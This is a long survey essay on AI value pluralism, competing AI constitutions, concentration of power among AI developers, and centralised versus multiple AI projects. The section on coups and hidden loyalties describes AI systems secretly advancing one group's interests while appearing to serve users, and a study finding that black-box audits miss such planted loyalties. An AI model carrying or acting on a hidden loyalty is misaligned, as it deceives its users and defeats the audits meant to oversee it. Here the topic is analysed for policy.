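The researchers removed one statement, that the AI should report illegal activity, as irrelevant because a chatbot of the time could not do so. *Courts for AI Constitutions* (Darmon and Reed, 2026) opens with almost that case: Claude works out from routine tasks that a chemical manufacturer is falsifying its groundwater reports, and the manufacturer ignores its warnings. Whether an AI should report illegal activity had become a hard question within a few years, which is a good reason to allow amendments to an AI's constitution and, as the paper argues, to have a court interpret it.

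### Values that nobody holds yet

Emergent value is value that would appear only when different outlooks meet, such as an idea that neither side held before. *Model Plurality*, a 2024 position paper, raises the concern that similar models will prevent this by making people's ontologies, the categories into which they divide the world, alike. Mushkani (2026) adds in *AI Pluralism and the Worlds It Misses* that an AI system's ontology determines what can count as a harm or as evidence, often before the people affected have any say.

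The residents fighting the demolition of their street could run into this problem. Suppose the city's AI compares plans by number of homes, traffic, trees and age of the buildings, but leaves out the fact that neighbours look after one another's children. A progressive AI and a conservative one might weigh the four categories differently, but both would leave out the childcare. If most residents draft their objections with such AIs, they may stop mentioning it too.

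A new constitution would do little to stop AI from narrowing people's concepts, because a model acquires most of its own concepts in pre-training, from the text it learns to predict. *Model Plurality* looks for variety in the data, architecture, training method and wider ecosystem of models, but a thousand constitutions for one pre-trained model would vary only the training method. The narrowing is also difficult to measure, since nobody can list the ideas people would otherwise have had.

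### Lock-in and agreeable company

The guest essay *What If AI Alignment Is a Skill, Not a State?*, published by 12 Grams of Carbon, points out that every generation has been wrong about something. This is the best reason to fear locking in an AI's values. An AI trained on respectable European opinion in 1850 would have defended a husband's control of his wife's property. If AIs had many different constitutions, a society that changed its mind could turn to an alternative already in use. But if nobody could amend those constitutions, their values would still be locked in. Lawyers have a similar dispute about national constitutions. Originalists hold that a constitution keeps the meaning it had at its adoption, while living constitutionalists want its meaning to respond to new circumstances and values.

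Variety can also produce lock-in on a small scale, if each person chooses an AI that agrees with them. Churches and party newspapers have long brought like-minded people together, and pluralism depends on such groups, but their members still had to deal with teachers, doctors and colleagues who disagreed with them. Someone whose tutor, doctor and secretary are all the same like-minded AI would meet fewer people who disagree. A developer could require every version to present the strongest objections to its own values, though users who dislike this might look for a version that doesn't.

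### How many people should hold power?

In *The value of moral diversity*, the research group Forethought uses mathematics to address a related question, which is how many people should share power after AI has sharply accelerated technological progress, if the only aim is the best possible long-run future. It estimates roughly 10,000 to 1,000,000, assuming that any two of them differ as much as two randomly chosen people do.

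The central model has a few people with the right values, whom Forethought calls bodhisattvas and who want to fill the universe with flourishing beings. A few rivals want the same resources for incompatible ends. Everyone else is easygoing and cares mainly about what happens nearby. When distant galaxies come up for auction, the easygoing majority doesn't bid, so bodhisattvas and rivals divide them in proportion to their numbers. If a fraction *p* of people are bodhisattvas, a fraction *q* are rivals and *N* people hold power, the bodhisattvas can expect to control this share:

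*p*/(*p* + *q*) × [1 − (1 − *p* − *q*)^*N*]

The part in square brackets is the chance that the group includes at least one bodhisattva or rival. Adding powerholders helps until that chance is close to 1, and after that it makes no difference on average.

Forethought then adds destroyers, people willing and able to ruin everything for everyone. A larger group is more likely to include one. In the table below, one person in 10,000 is a bodhisattva and one in 10,000 is a rival, as in Forethought's example. The last column adds one destroyer per 100,000 people, a rate within Forethought's guessed range.

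| Powerholders | Expected share of the best future, no destroyers | With destroyers |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 9.1% | 9.0% |
| 10,000 | 43.2% | 39.1% |
| 100,000 | 50.0% | 18.4% |
| 1,000,000 | 50.0% | 0.002% |

With destroyers, the best number is about 15,000, but it changes a great deal with the guesses. It would be about 380 if one person in a hundred were a bodhisattva and one in a hundred a rival, and about 90,000 if each type were one in a million. Forethought's estimate for bodhisattvas, the product of three rough guesses, ranges from one person in four to one in a million. Forethought also thinks it rather unlikely that any single person could destroy so much, so its overall range extends beyond the best number for this version of the model.

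Larger groups can also pay for what Forethought calls moral public goods, which everyone values a little but nobody values enough to fund alone. Suppose a unit of money spent on such a good is worth *m* to each person, and a unit spent on their private aims is worth 1. An agreement that all *N* people contribute is worthwhile once *N* × *m* is at least 1, so a good with an *m* of one in a million needs a million contributors. This is Olson's collective action problem with the optimistic assumption that a million people can make a binding agreement. Better moral reflection needs fewer people. Most of the benefit of having equals who disagree with you comes with the first 10 to 100 people, and the benefit of having someone to champion each rare outlook lasts up to about 10,000.

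Forethought stresses that its figures are very sensitive to its model's assumptions. It suspects the true optimum is higher, partly because the model leaves out fairness. It also warns that people who seize power together tend to be alike, so 10,000 employees of one company would bring much less diversity than the model assumes.

The model's count includes only people with power, so a thousand constitutions written by five companies would not raise it. An AI with a rare outlook might still champion that outlook by working out its most persuasive version. Forethought doubts that people without power could do this well, because they would lack resources and depend on the goodwill of the powerful. An AI that its owner can switch off is in much the same position. However, Forethought points out that one curious powerholder could ask an AI to make the best case for every known value system. Powerholders'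 willingness to hear such cases may therefore matter more than how many kinds of AI they own.

### Who can rewrite each one?

A single model can express many views. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three ways to do this. An Overton-pluralistic model gives the whole range of reasonable answers. A steerable one adopts a perspective on request. A distributional one answers in the same proportions as a given population, so if 60 per cent of a city wants a street demolished, the model favours demolition six times in ten. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) adds that designers must also decide whose opinions to match, such as a country's or a subgroup's.

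This design is cheap, and it exposes users to views they did not choose. But the developer decides which answers are reasonable. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) argues that the usual training on average human ratings hides legitimate differences, and *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (2026) warns that an interface can make varied output sound the same. Acting on many views is harder than describing them. An AI can describe five views on who should come first on a hospital waiting list, but it has to put someone first. *Positive Alignment* (2026) concludes that the designer has to make a moral choice where values are fundamentally opposed.

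*A Thousand AI Constitutions* proposes that one company offer many models, each of which can act consistently on its own values. Anthropic already has some specialised models that do not fully fit its main constitution. But a company that offers many models could still quickly rewrite or withdraw all of them. *Plurality of Value Pluralism and AI Value Alignment* separates the choice of values from the question of who may legitimately make that choice, and offering more models changes only the first. In Free Systems' *The Enlightened Absolutists* (2026), the political scientist Andy Hall argues that constitutions restrain power by dividing it and deterring abuse. A company that can amend its models' constitutions at will is not restrained in either way.

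When many companies each offer a model, no company can rewrite the values of the others' models, and a user whose AI changes for the worse can switch to another. The models may still be alike, for the reasons Mitic and colleagues give, and a government could pressure all the companies at once.

| Design | Who sets the values | What one company can rewrite or switch off |
|---|---|---|
| One model, many views | One developer, including the limits of what is reasonable | Every view |
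| One company, many models | One company, perhaps with outside advice | Every model |
| Many companies, one model each | Each company for its own model | Its own model only |

The designs can be combined, and the weakness of the second can be partly fixed. A company could let a church or a trade union write the constitution for its own version and give it a copy of the trained parameters. If the group could pay for the computing, it could then keep running its AI even after the company had withdrawn all the others. It could also amend the constitution and retrain the model itself, although the concepts from pre-training would remain largely the company's.

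## The case that a few developers would end up in control

Some writers argue that the owners of leading AI systems could come to control much of society, even with several companies competing, because major institutions may run on those systems. A church with its own copy of a model need not worry about what the company that trained it does next, but its members still deal with banks, courts and ministries, which may run on AI that the church has no say in.

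### From a lead in AI to control

Stead and Hobbs' point that rulers and employers depend on other people is clearest in large undertakings. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak and Amazon needs 1.5 million, according to *Extreme power concentration* by 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation that counts this issue among the world's most pressing problems. Workers can quit, strike or talk to a journalist. Rose Hadshar, a researcher at Forethought, told Zershaaneh Qureshi in an interview recorded in December 2025 that people's labour gives them leverage because nobody can take it from them. She expects AI to remove that leverage by making it much easier to turn money into work. A billionaire today has to find people who have the right skills and are willing to do the job, and organisations become inefficient beyond a certain size, but the owner of an AI system can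 run as many copies as the available chips allow.

Governments have a selfish reason to look after their citizens, who pay more tax when they are healthy and productive. 80,000 Hours fears that this reason would also disappear if AI companies supplied most government revenue.

Partial automation could increase some workers' leverage for a while. If AI does nine-tenths of the work of running a port, the few people who do the rest can still close it, and, as Olson argued, small groups organise more easily. Workers as a whole lose their leverage only once AI can do nearly everything, but a ruler may need to replace only soldiers, police and senior officials.

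Developers can keep their strongest models for themselves. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on such internal use from the testing organisation Apollo Research, warns that companies could acquire abilities traditionally held by states, such as advanced cyberweapons, without the democratic checks that states face. *AI Behind Closed Doors* and 80,000 Hours both raise concerns about AI taking over AI research, because each improvement would then speed up the next.

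A developer's lead could come to matter more even if it never grew longer. Suppose one company stays three months ahead of its nearest rival and the amount of work each company's AI can do doubles every year. The leader's AI can then do 19 per cent more than the rival's. If automated research cuts the doubling time to one month, the leader's AI can do eight times as much with the same three-month lead. The gap closes again when progress slows, and 80,000 Hours accepts that the acceleration may be weak or brief.

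Developers also decide what customers may do with the models they sell. In 2026 Anthropic adopted a policy that could worsen some answers without telling users when they seemed to be training competing AI systems, but reversed course after researchers complained. Andy Konwinski, in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, objected less to the policy than to Anthropic's assumption that it had the right to decide. He fears a "permissioned frontier", where researchers need a few companies' consent to work on the most advanced AI.

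Governments and citizens could then come to depend on a few developers' AI. 80,000 Hours describes an invented company, Apex AI, whose model learns to do AI research in 2029. Competitors in the United States and China follow within months. The US government, afraid of China, puts all American AI development under a council. Apex gets three of the nine seats and supplies the council's security systems, data analysis and AI advisers. When the president later tries to stop Apex from merging with a rival called Paradox, the council's economic models predict a collapse and the attempt fails. Citizens who ask their own AI advisers about the merger hear persuasive arguments for it, since most of these advisers come from Apex or Paradox.

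In this story, competition between the two companies doesn't protect the public because both want the merger. An adviser from a third company might have exposed the slanted forecast. The government also makes things worse by merging the rival projects, a policy with serious defenders.

Finally, wealth brings influence over the rules. In the extreme case, one company becomes larger than the rest of the world economy. If a company with 1 per cent of the world economy, slightly more than any has today, grew by 50 per cent a year while everything else grew by 3 per cent, it would have half the world economy after about 12 years and 99 per cent after about 24. If rivals caught up after two years and its growth fell to the same rate as everyone else's, it would stay at about 2 per cent.

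Competition therefore makes total dominance much less likely, but 2 per cent of the world economy is still more than nearly every government collects in revenue. A company that rich could lobby each legislator individually, and 80,000 Hours imagines it offering AI help with re-election campaigns. How well such lobbying would work is uncertain, since people may be harder to persuade than they are in the scenario.

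### Hadshar's version without a coup

Hadshar defines extreme power concentration as a small elite controlling the world's political and economic decisions in practice, whatever the law says. She describes three routes to it, which reinforce one another. People may seize power deliberately, wealth may gather in a few hands, and ordinary people may lose the ability to understand what is happening and to act together.

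Qureshi objected that Americans would never give up voting rights that took decades to win. Hadshar agreed, and described a scenario in which the United States still holds elections. Small groups within the parties choose the candidates with help from AI systems run by large technology companies, and these systems favour candidates who approve of the companies. Nobody has a job, so candidates compete to offer the most generous state benefits. Voters are getting richer and accept the arrangement. A few oligarchs decide foreign policy and investment, and influence public opinion on questions such as whether AIs deserve rights.

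In this story no candidate runs against the companies, which seems implausible because millions of people who had lost their jobs might well vote for one. To prevent such a candidacy, the companies would have to slant the advice that every party receives. They might do this without coordinating if they all had the same interest in the outcome. If their interests differed, at least one party could get honest advice, so it matters whether a real market resembles Ardenia or Belmar.

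Qureshi also asked why people would not simply distrust an AI's account of its owners. Hadshar answered that slightly slanted AI advice might be more dangerous than very bad advice, because people would stop using an AI whose advice was very bad. She expects events to move so fast that nobody can keep up without AI, and worries more about journalists and the Supreme Court than about the public as a whole.

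In the less extreme version of her scenario, a fairly broad set of organisations is in charge and elections no longer matter much, which is close to what Dahl called a competitive oligarchy. She doubts that rivalry among those organisations would necessarily end the arrangement. Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union fell partly because rival powers conquered or outperformed them, but future rivals might use AI to enforce a permanent division of the world between them, though she does not know whether this will be technically possible.

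Hadshar said in the same interview that she would expect only moderate concentration, within the historical range, if AI never advanced beyond its level at the time. Her argument is a forecast about AI that can do most or all human work, so evidence from today's market can neither confirm nor refute it.

### Coups and hidden loyalties

The other version does involve a coup. In *AI-enabled coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue that a small group with AI that surpasses top human experts in areas such as strategy, weapons development and cyberattack could do without the soldiers and officials that even dictators now rely on. They think the most likely plotters are heads of state, military officials and the leaders of frontier AI projects, and that a coup could happen even in an established democracy.

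A head of state might openly order military AI that obeys him rather than the law. An AI system could also have a hidden loyalty, appearing to serve its users while secretly advancing the interests of one person or group. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes Davidson and colleagues, who compare such a system to a human spy and warn that a few compromised systems could give rise to an entire AI workforce. It also reproduces their judgement that leaders within AI projects pose the greatest risk, though officials or foreign adversaries could introduce a hidden loyalty too.

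Testing a model may not be enough to reveal a hidden loyalty. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026), auditors who could only question models built with hidden loyalties mostly missed them, while checks of the training data reliably caught the tampering. A defence ministry would therefore want the right to inspect how its supplier trained a model.

A government could also buy AI systems from several developers, as Davidson and colleagues recommend, so that one company's hidden loyalty does not end up in every system. But a coup may succeed without controlling every system. 80,000 Hours points out that a few battalions have sometimes taken power by persuading the rest of the army not to intervene. If one of three suppliers were disloyal, the country would be safe only if the other two suppliers' systems intervened.

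Mature democracies almost never have coups, which offers some reassurance, but how much depends on why. AI could remove the obstacle if plotters fail because they cannot recruit enough people, but much of it would remain if they fail because courts, parties and the public refuse to recognise them. 80,000 Hours also suggests that fear of their AI turning on them might deter some plotters.

### Personal agents as gateways

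A few developers could also gain control in a more ordinary way, through consumer products. The Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, is concerned about personal AI agents that can buy things, send emails and make reservations for their users. Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceX, Google and Microsoft have all offered one since mid-2026. Max von Thun argues in *AI agents could make Big Tech bigger* that people can switch between chatbots fairly easily, but that an agent that knows their preferences and uses their bank, calendar and email accounts is much harder to leave.

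Suppose a user would need $200 worth of time to switch to another agent, because they would have to reconnect accounts and teach it their preferences. Their present agent could steer them to purchases that cost an extra $150 and still keep them, even if they noticed. Across 100 million users, its owner and partners could take $15 billion. If switching took five minutes, they could take almost nothing from users who noticed, but many never would, because they see only the options the agent presents.

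The largest companies can also build agents into products that people already use. Google bundles Gemini with its search engine and Android phones, Meta bundles its agent Muse with WhatsApp and Instagram, and Microsoft bundles Copilot with Office. George Colville's *The Next Big Tech Monopoly Could Be Your Personal AI Agent* (2026) lists 29 Google products around the company's assistant and 18 Microsoft products around Copilot. He says the companies want one agent to be the only interface through which people shop, read the news, contact friends and deal with the government. Whoever owned such an agent could charge merchants for access, favour some news stories over others, or cut people off from services they need. If the residents fighting their city's demolition plan sent out a petition, their neighbours' agents might file it as junk mail.

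France's competition authority described a similar danger in July 2026. Clubic's *L'Autorité de la concurrence pointe la mainmise d'OpenAI, Anthropic et Google* reports that launching an agent is cheap because it can run on another company's model, but reaching users is difficult when tech giants build their own agents into operating systems, browsers and office software. PPC Land's *France flags lock-in risk* notes that the opinion is advisory and accuses no company of breaking the law.

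For now, some powerful firms are refusing access to AI agents. The Journal's *Could an AI agent work for you* reports that Amazon has blocked Muse, Delta Air Lines has stopped agents from booking flights, and JPMorgan Chase's chief executive has said the bank will keep outside agents out of customers' accounts. This is what Galbraith called countervailing power, and it makes a single gateway to everything less likely. But these firms are protecting their own position, and others make deals instead. Walmart and Gap let Muse shop with them, so a user may get an agent that searches only its developer's partners.

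### How few people control a developer

Control can also be concentrated within a single developer. Anthropic's October 2026 filing to go public set out five classes of shares (Lichtenberg 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*; NDTV Profit, *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*).

| Class | Main holders | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders | One per share, but never more than 49.9% in total |
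| E | Employees other than the founders | Limited matters only |
| F | A company that the seven founders own | 50.1% on most matters, from a single share |
| N | Business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects a majority of the board, with a single share |

According to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, each founder has one vote on how to use the Class F share, so four people can direct it. If the founders cannot reach a majority, the share follows the split among Class A votes. It disappears once fewer than three founders have remained in their joint company for 90 days.

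The founders' control does not depend on how much of Anthropic they own. A second article from Financial Express puts each founder's holding at about 3.2 per cent of the Class A shares after the listing, or about 22 per cent for all seven. Each has pledged to give away 80 per cent of their equity. If they do, together they would own less than 5 per cent of the Class A shares and still control 50.1 per cent of the vote.

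The trust is supposed to be a check on them. Its trustees have no financial interest in the company and choose their own successors, so it has something like the separate will that Madison wanted for each branch of government. But it can dismiss the chief executive only through the directors it elects. loops (2026) noted in the LessWrong post *Anthropic's corporate structure* that the agreement governing the trust was not public. According to Mowshowitz (2026) in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the founders can overrule the trust if employees side with them.

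There is a case for insulating founders from investors. On the day Anthropic's shares began trading, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to take as long as necessary to make AI systems safe and said, "We will not bend to either business or political pressure," according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. Founders who can outvote impatient investors are better able to keep that promise. But the same votes also protect them from investors who want more caution, which makes the promise easier to break.

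Anthropic is not unusual. Lichtenberg reports that 15 of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of shares. Only a handful of people may therefore have the final say over five developers, though laws, contracts and staff who can resign still limit what those people can do.

### What competition, elections and courts can prevent

Critics of this account reply that competition spreads AI and makes it cheaper. According to etailment's *Agentic Commerce* (2026), the economist Mert Demirer and colleagues found that the number of commercial models is growing strongly, prices are falling steeply and no model dominates every use. The International Center for Law & Economics, a think tank, cites the rapid pace of releases as evidence of intense rivalry over AI assistants. Von Thun himself concedes that the market for agents is still competitive.

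Competition is a strong answer to the fear that developers will withhold their best models, because a company that holds back loses sales to one that does not. It also limits how rich any one developer can become. It is a weaker answer to the fear that customers will come to depend on one developer. A ministry can change suppliers at first, but according to etailment, switching becomes harder as organisations fit their data and processes to one model. Competition also does nothing to keep workers and officials necessary. If anything, it speeds up their replacement by making AI cheaper.

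The other main reply is that elections, courts and customers still constrain companies. Voters can elect a government that taxes or breaks up the largest developers, and a coalition of advocacy groups is already suing Anthropic and other developers, alleging that they knowingly built models capable of catastrophic harm (Moran 2026, *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*). 80,000 Hours adds that almost everyone, including most of today's powerful people, would lose from extreme concentration of power and so has a reason to resist it.

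Laws and elections can stop wealth from turning into control over the rules, and can make governments less dependent on a single supplier. They work best while governments still need people, since a judge would have little means of enforcing a ruling if AI systems loyal to the losing side had replaced the officials who carry it out. Hadshar worries that checks and balances developed over centuries for human speeds may not work at the speed of AI. The argument that laws and elections can prevent a few developers from taking control is therefore much stronger now than it would be after widespread automation, which gives those who fear that outcome a reason to act early.

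### What this camp proposes

Interoperability, the ability of rival products to work with the same systems, would make it easier for users to switch agents. On 16 July 2026 the European Commission ordered Google to give rival AI services access to 11 Android features that its own services use, including tools that let an assistant operate other apps. Google has appealed. In *Europe Can Open Phones to Rival AI* (2026), Anda Bologa supports opening phones but warns that users may not be able to judge whether a rival assistant will keep a conversation or email secure. But BEREC, the body of European telecoms regulators, thinks common technical protocols could make switching easier or strengthen whoever owns the interface people use, according to InfoCom's *Ο BEREC εντοπίζει κινδύνους για το ανοιχτό διαδίκτυο από την AI* (2026).

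The Commission's order relies on the Digital Markets Act, the EU law that regulates the largest online platforms. Kirkwood (2026) reports in *What the EU's First Digital Markets Act Review Actually Changes* that the EU decided in an April 2026 review not to add generative AI to the services the act covers for now. The EU can therefore open Android to rival assistants, but the act does not yet treat a chatbot as a platform in its own right.

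A legal duty to users would address harm that switching does not remove. Sally Hubbard's *Who Do AI Agents Work For?*, a report for the Open Markets Institute, argues that agents should either work for their users or make it clear when they are working for a company. Requiring agents to work for users protects people more, because a disclosure is easy to ignore, but it is harder to enforce, since a court would have to decide whether a bad recommendation was biased or just unlucky. For businesses that build on someone else's model, *AI Neutrality* (2026) recommends a rule similar to net neutrality, which forbids broadband providers from favouring some online services over others.

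Another group of proposals would spread access to the strongest AI. 80,000 Hours wants developers to share it widely where that is safe, and otherwise with several trusted bodies, such as Congress and independent auditors. It also suggests building data centres in democracies outside the United States. Konwinski calls for a public research commons with enough computing power to work at the frontier, while accepting that it could not match the largest companies' budgets. Hadshar favours giving several branches of government the best systems, so that a legislature or court could examine what the executive's AI tells it.

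Some of these measures merely move power from one group to another. Strict government oversight makes a coup by a company harder but may help officials who want to stage their own. Hadshar gives the example of a well-meaning company that builds a hidden off switch into its AI in case a government uses it to seize power. Audits that remove all hidden loyalties would also remove that safeguard. She is somewhat hopeful because many people still have a little power each, and AI might help them organise quickly.

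Giving every branch of government access to AI mostly avoids this problem, because more people can then check what an AI is doing. This protection depends on the branches having different suppliers. If Congress, the courts and the White House all used the same company's model, a hidden slant in that model would mislead all three.

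## The case for fewer AI projects

A government that buys AI from several companies protects itself against hidden bias in any one company's system, but it also keeps several companies in a race. Some writers think the race is the greater danger. They argue that competitors cut safety work to keep pace, that each additional project gives spies another place to steal a model from, and that wide access helps people who want to do harm.

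### The first replies to OpenAI

Days after OpenAI launched in December 2015, Scott Alexander answered its founders with a parable in *Should AI Be Open?* In it, a group of people in 1920 worry that the first nation with an atomic bomb will rule the world. To prevent this, they invent a bomb that anyone can build from Model T Ford parts and mail the instructions to every household. But a small mistake in building the bomb destroys half the planet, and within a week the whole planet is gone.

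Altman had said that many good AIs would restrain a Dr. Evil. Alexander was more worried about a "Dr. Amoral", who means no harm but skips the testing in order to finish first. He thought anyone who could use a superhuman AI for evil would already have solved the hardest problem, getting it to do what its makers intend. A careful Dr. Good would lose a fair race to Dr. Amoral, so he needs a head start. He might get one if the best researchers see the danger and join him, but he would lose it by publishing his results.

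Alexander accepted that OpenAI would be right if AI improved slowly and stayed easy to control, because many people would then have roughly equal AIs and the main worry would be who owned them. But he feared a sudden leap. Evolution took 20 million years to get from cows to hominids with spears, but only tens of thousands to get from spears to nuclear weapons. Progress since 2015 has looked more like the slow case, with several developers releasing comparable models within months of one another, but that may change. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* reports early signs of AI speeding up its own development, which OpenAI expects to increase competitive pressure among developers and nations.

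He was less persuasive about power. He assumed that the US government would break up a company that monopolised AI, as it had threatened to do to Microsoft, and he thought that even rule by Google would be far better than extinction. He did not consider that the government might by then depend on the company's AI.

Another early critique, the post *OpenAI makes humanity less safe*, pointed out that OpenAI's founders had feared DeepMind and then given it a close competitor. However dangerous DeepMind was before, it now had a reason to hurry. By sharing its results, OpenAI would also help others catch up, including some who cared less about safety. Anthropic did become another competitor, although its founders' experience at OpenAI probably mattered more than OpenAI's published results.

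### What a lead is worth

*Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, points out that a developer with a lead can pause to work on safety. Some of that work may be possible only once the system is almost complete. Suppose it takes six months, as in Bostrom's example. A developer that is eight months ahead can do the work and still finish first. If openness has cut its lead to two months, the same work leaves it four months behind a rival that skips it.

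A lead also lets a developer accept a worse product for the sake of safety. If a safe AI runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one, only a developer far ahead of the rest can build it without being overtaken. With more competitors, an agreement to wait is harder to reach, and at least one is more likely to go ahead regardless.

Bostrom doubted that rival AIs would protect people by checking one another. He noted that modern humans competed with each other constantly, and this did little to protect the other hominid species. Labs that share code may also build the same flaw into all their AIs. If a variety of AIs does help, a single developer could create one on purpose and keep the AIs evenly matched, but Bostrom acknowledged that a developer has little reason to build an AI whose goals differ from the developer's.

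His case against openness was limited. He wanted developers to be open about their safety methods and goals, and thought outsiders might notice risks that insiders had talked themselves out of seeing. He also agreed with OpenAI's founders that a close race makes a monopoly on AI's benefits less likely.

### When attack is easier than defence

Both arguments are strongest where attack is easier than defence. With Alexander's bomb, a single mistake anywhere is enough to cause disaster, and nobody can protect themselves from a neighbour's mistake. Bostrom's example is a microorganism that is cheap to engineer but too expensive to guard against. If many independent groups can make it, somebody will eventually release it, perhaps by accident or as part of a blackmail attempt.

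Suppose that one in every 100,000 people with access to a dangerous AI attempts a catastrophic attack in a given year. The figure is invented, but it gives the chance that at least one attack succeeds:

| People with access | No defence | Defenders stop 99% of attacks | Defenders stop 99.99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1% | 0.001% | 0.00001% |
| 10,000 | 9.5% | 0.1% | 0.001% |
| 1,000,000 | 99.995% | 9.5% | 0.1% |

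Altman in effect hopes that wide access will improve defence as well as add attackers. The improvement would have to be large. Going from a hundred users to a million multiplies attempted attacks by 10,000, so defenders who previously stopped none would have to stop 99.99 per cent just to keep the risk the same.

People now have the same argument about open-weight models. Alexander's *Open Questions On Open Weights* (Astral Codex Ten) notes that companies cannot turn criminals away from such models, at a time when AI may already be better than people at hacking. Supporters reply that criminals will get the models anyway and that everyone else can use them for defence. That reply is stronger for hacking than for engineered diseases, because software patches spread faster than vaccines.

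Bostrom concluded that the world may need what he called a singleton, an order with one coordinated decision-making agency at the highest level. A singleton need not be a dictatorship, since many people's wishes could shape its decisions. Someone could therefore want a single authority over engineered diseases and pluralism about nearly everything else, although an authority strong enough to control those diseases might extend its control to other matters.

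### One Western project or several?

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a self-described rough research note, weighs these arguments against the fear of concentrated power. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do essentially all the useful work that people do. The paper considers how merging Western AGI development into a single project would affect racing, security and power.

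Merging the Western companies' AI projects would end the race between them. The benefit might be modest, because regulation could slow the companies down without a merger, and teams inside one project might still compete. Rivalry has good effects too, since companies examine each other's systems, publish safety research to look responsible, and sell safer products if customers can tell the difference.

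Merging the West's AI projects could help or hurt it in the race with China. A project with all the West's computing power might pull so far ahead that it could stop and check its work without losing its lead. But China might respond by merging its own projects, perhaps more efficiently, or by blockading Taiwan, where most of the world's advanced chips are made. A large bureaucracy with no domestic rivals might also innovate less. And politicians who had justified the merger by the need to beat China would find it hard to halt the project.

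By simple arithmetic, one project is less likely to have a model stolen than several. If each of five projects has a 5 per cent chance a year of having its model stolen, the chance of at least one theft is about 23 per cent. A single project could also expect the best protection the US government has. But it would attract earlier and more determined attacks, and if it grew large enough it might have more staff and buildings to infiltrate than the separate projects put together. With these figures, the extra attacks would have to more than quadruple the single project's risk of theft to cancel its advantage.

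Forethought thinks merging projects is more likely to keep models from criminals and smaller states than from China, which would be capable and highly motivated. It also sees no reason in principle why the government could not secure several projects, though it says its researchers are not security experts.

A single project would clearly concentrate power more than several would. It would have no Western competitor with the skill and motive to expose wrongdoing or a hidden loyalty, and it would be under less pressure to sell its best models to others. It would also be closer to the government, because a president can pay more attention to one project than to five. How much more concentrated power became would depend on the project's design. The law could, for example, limit the project to basic training and safety testing and require it to share its models with many companies, which would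 adapt and sell them. The law could also forbid the project to lobby or invest in the media.

Forethought considers such checks weaker than competition because they would be "a matter of policy, not competitive survival". A company with rivals sells its best model to keep its customers, whoever is in office. A single project would share its models because a rule required it, and officials could suspend that rule in the name of national security. By then, nobody outside the project would have comparable AI to resist with.

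Competition, like a rule about sharing, depends on policy, since a government can approve a merger or stop enforcing antitrust law. But competition is harder to end, because it would mean buying out or shutting down several organisations that would fight to survive, while there may be nobody whose livelihood depends on a sharing rule.

Forethought's best guess is that centralising AI development would probably be bad overall, because it would concentrate power, but it stresses how uncertain this is. Much depends on how likely AI is to escape human control. Suppose, with invented numbers, that merging projects would cut that risk by a fifth but add three percentage points to the risk of permanent dictatorship. Merging would then remove one point of risk for someone who puts the chance of losing control at 5 per cent, and ten points for someone who puts it at 50 per cent, while adding three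 points for both. Forethought puts the risk of catastrophe from AI with the wrong goals below 10 per cent, and doubts that merging would reduce it much anyway.

### Who wants a single project?

Most advocates of a single American project begin with concerns about China and security. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which Congress created, made a "Manhattan Project-like program" for AGI its top recommendation in 2024 (The Washington Times, 2024). In Situational Awareness' *IV. The Project*, the former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted that the leading labs would merge "voluntarily" (his quotation marks) because no start-up could withstand all-out espionage.

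*America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) proposes new data centres designed for security from the start, arguing that private labs are culturally and economically unable to protect their work. It acknowledges that the project would concentrate power and need oversight. It also calls for the project to disrupt similar efforts by adversaries. A national project of this kind would turn the AI race into one between states rather than end it. So would a fallback plan in AI Futures Project's *Early US policy priorities for AGI*, in which the United States builds a lead of at least a year, partly by sabotaging uncooperative Chinese projects, and then uses that lead to do safety research.

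Others want public ownership because they distrust the companies' owners. *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (Ackerman, 2026) argues that oligarchs should not control such a dangerous technology. This is the same fear as in the previous section, but the proposed remedy is the opposite. According to a report on SoylentNews, even Altman wrote in early 2026 that it "might be better if building AGI were a government project", though he thought this unlikely. The Defense Department had just threatened to use the Defense Production Act against Anthropic, which lets a president make companies accept defence contracts.

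R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) replies that every major technological revolution brings calls for central control, and that the arguments are always the same. The choice may be less stark than either side suggests. In *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, Kalash (2026) expects governments to gain influence gradually through subsidies, vetoes and shareholdings, and notes reports that OpenAI has discussed giving the US government a 5 per cent stake.

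*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) contains the most detailed list of safeguards for a national project. Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether to have one. She recommends a board of technical experts that Congress would empower to block the training of new models. Technical staff as well as leaders could trigger an emergency pause. Staff who disagreed with a decision could have a representative argue their case anonymously. Warnings would travel through a system like the one US intelligence agencies set up in 1959. Within a year, that system cut the time urgent news took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one hour.

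These measures would help honest leaders hear bad news in time. Against a president determined to misuse the project, only the board would offer much protection, because he could not repeal its powers alone. But the board, too, is policy in Forethought's sense.

William MacAskill, a philosopher at Forethought, tries to avoid this problem in *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). He tentatively favours a joint project founded by the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. He models it on Intelsat, the international organisation that owned the global satellite communications network and the subject of his earlier Forethought paper with Hadshar, *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025). Members would ban frontier training outside the project, and other countries that agreed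 to stop their own frontier training would get a share of the project's profits and access to its models.

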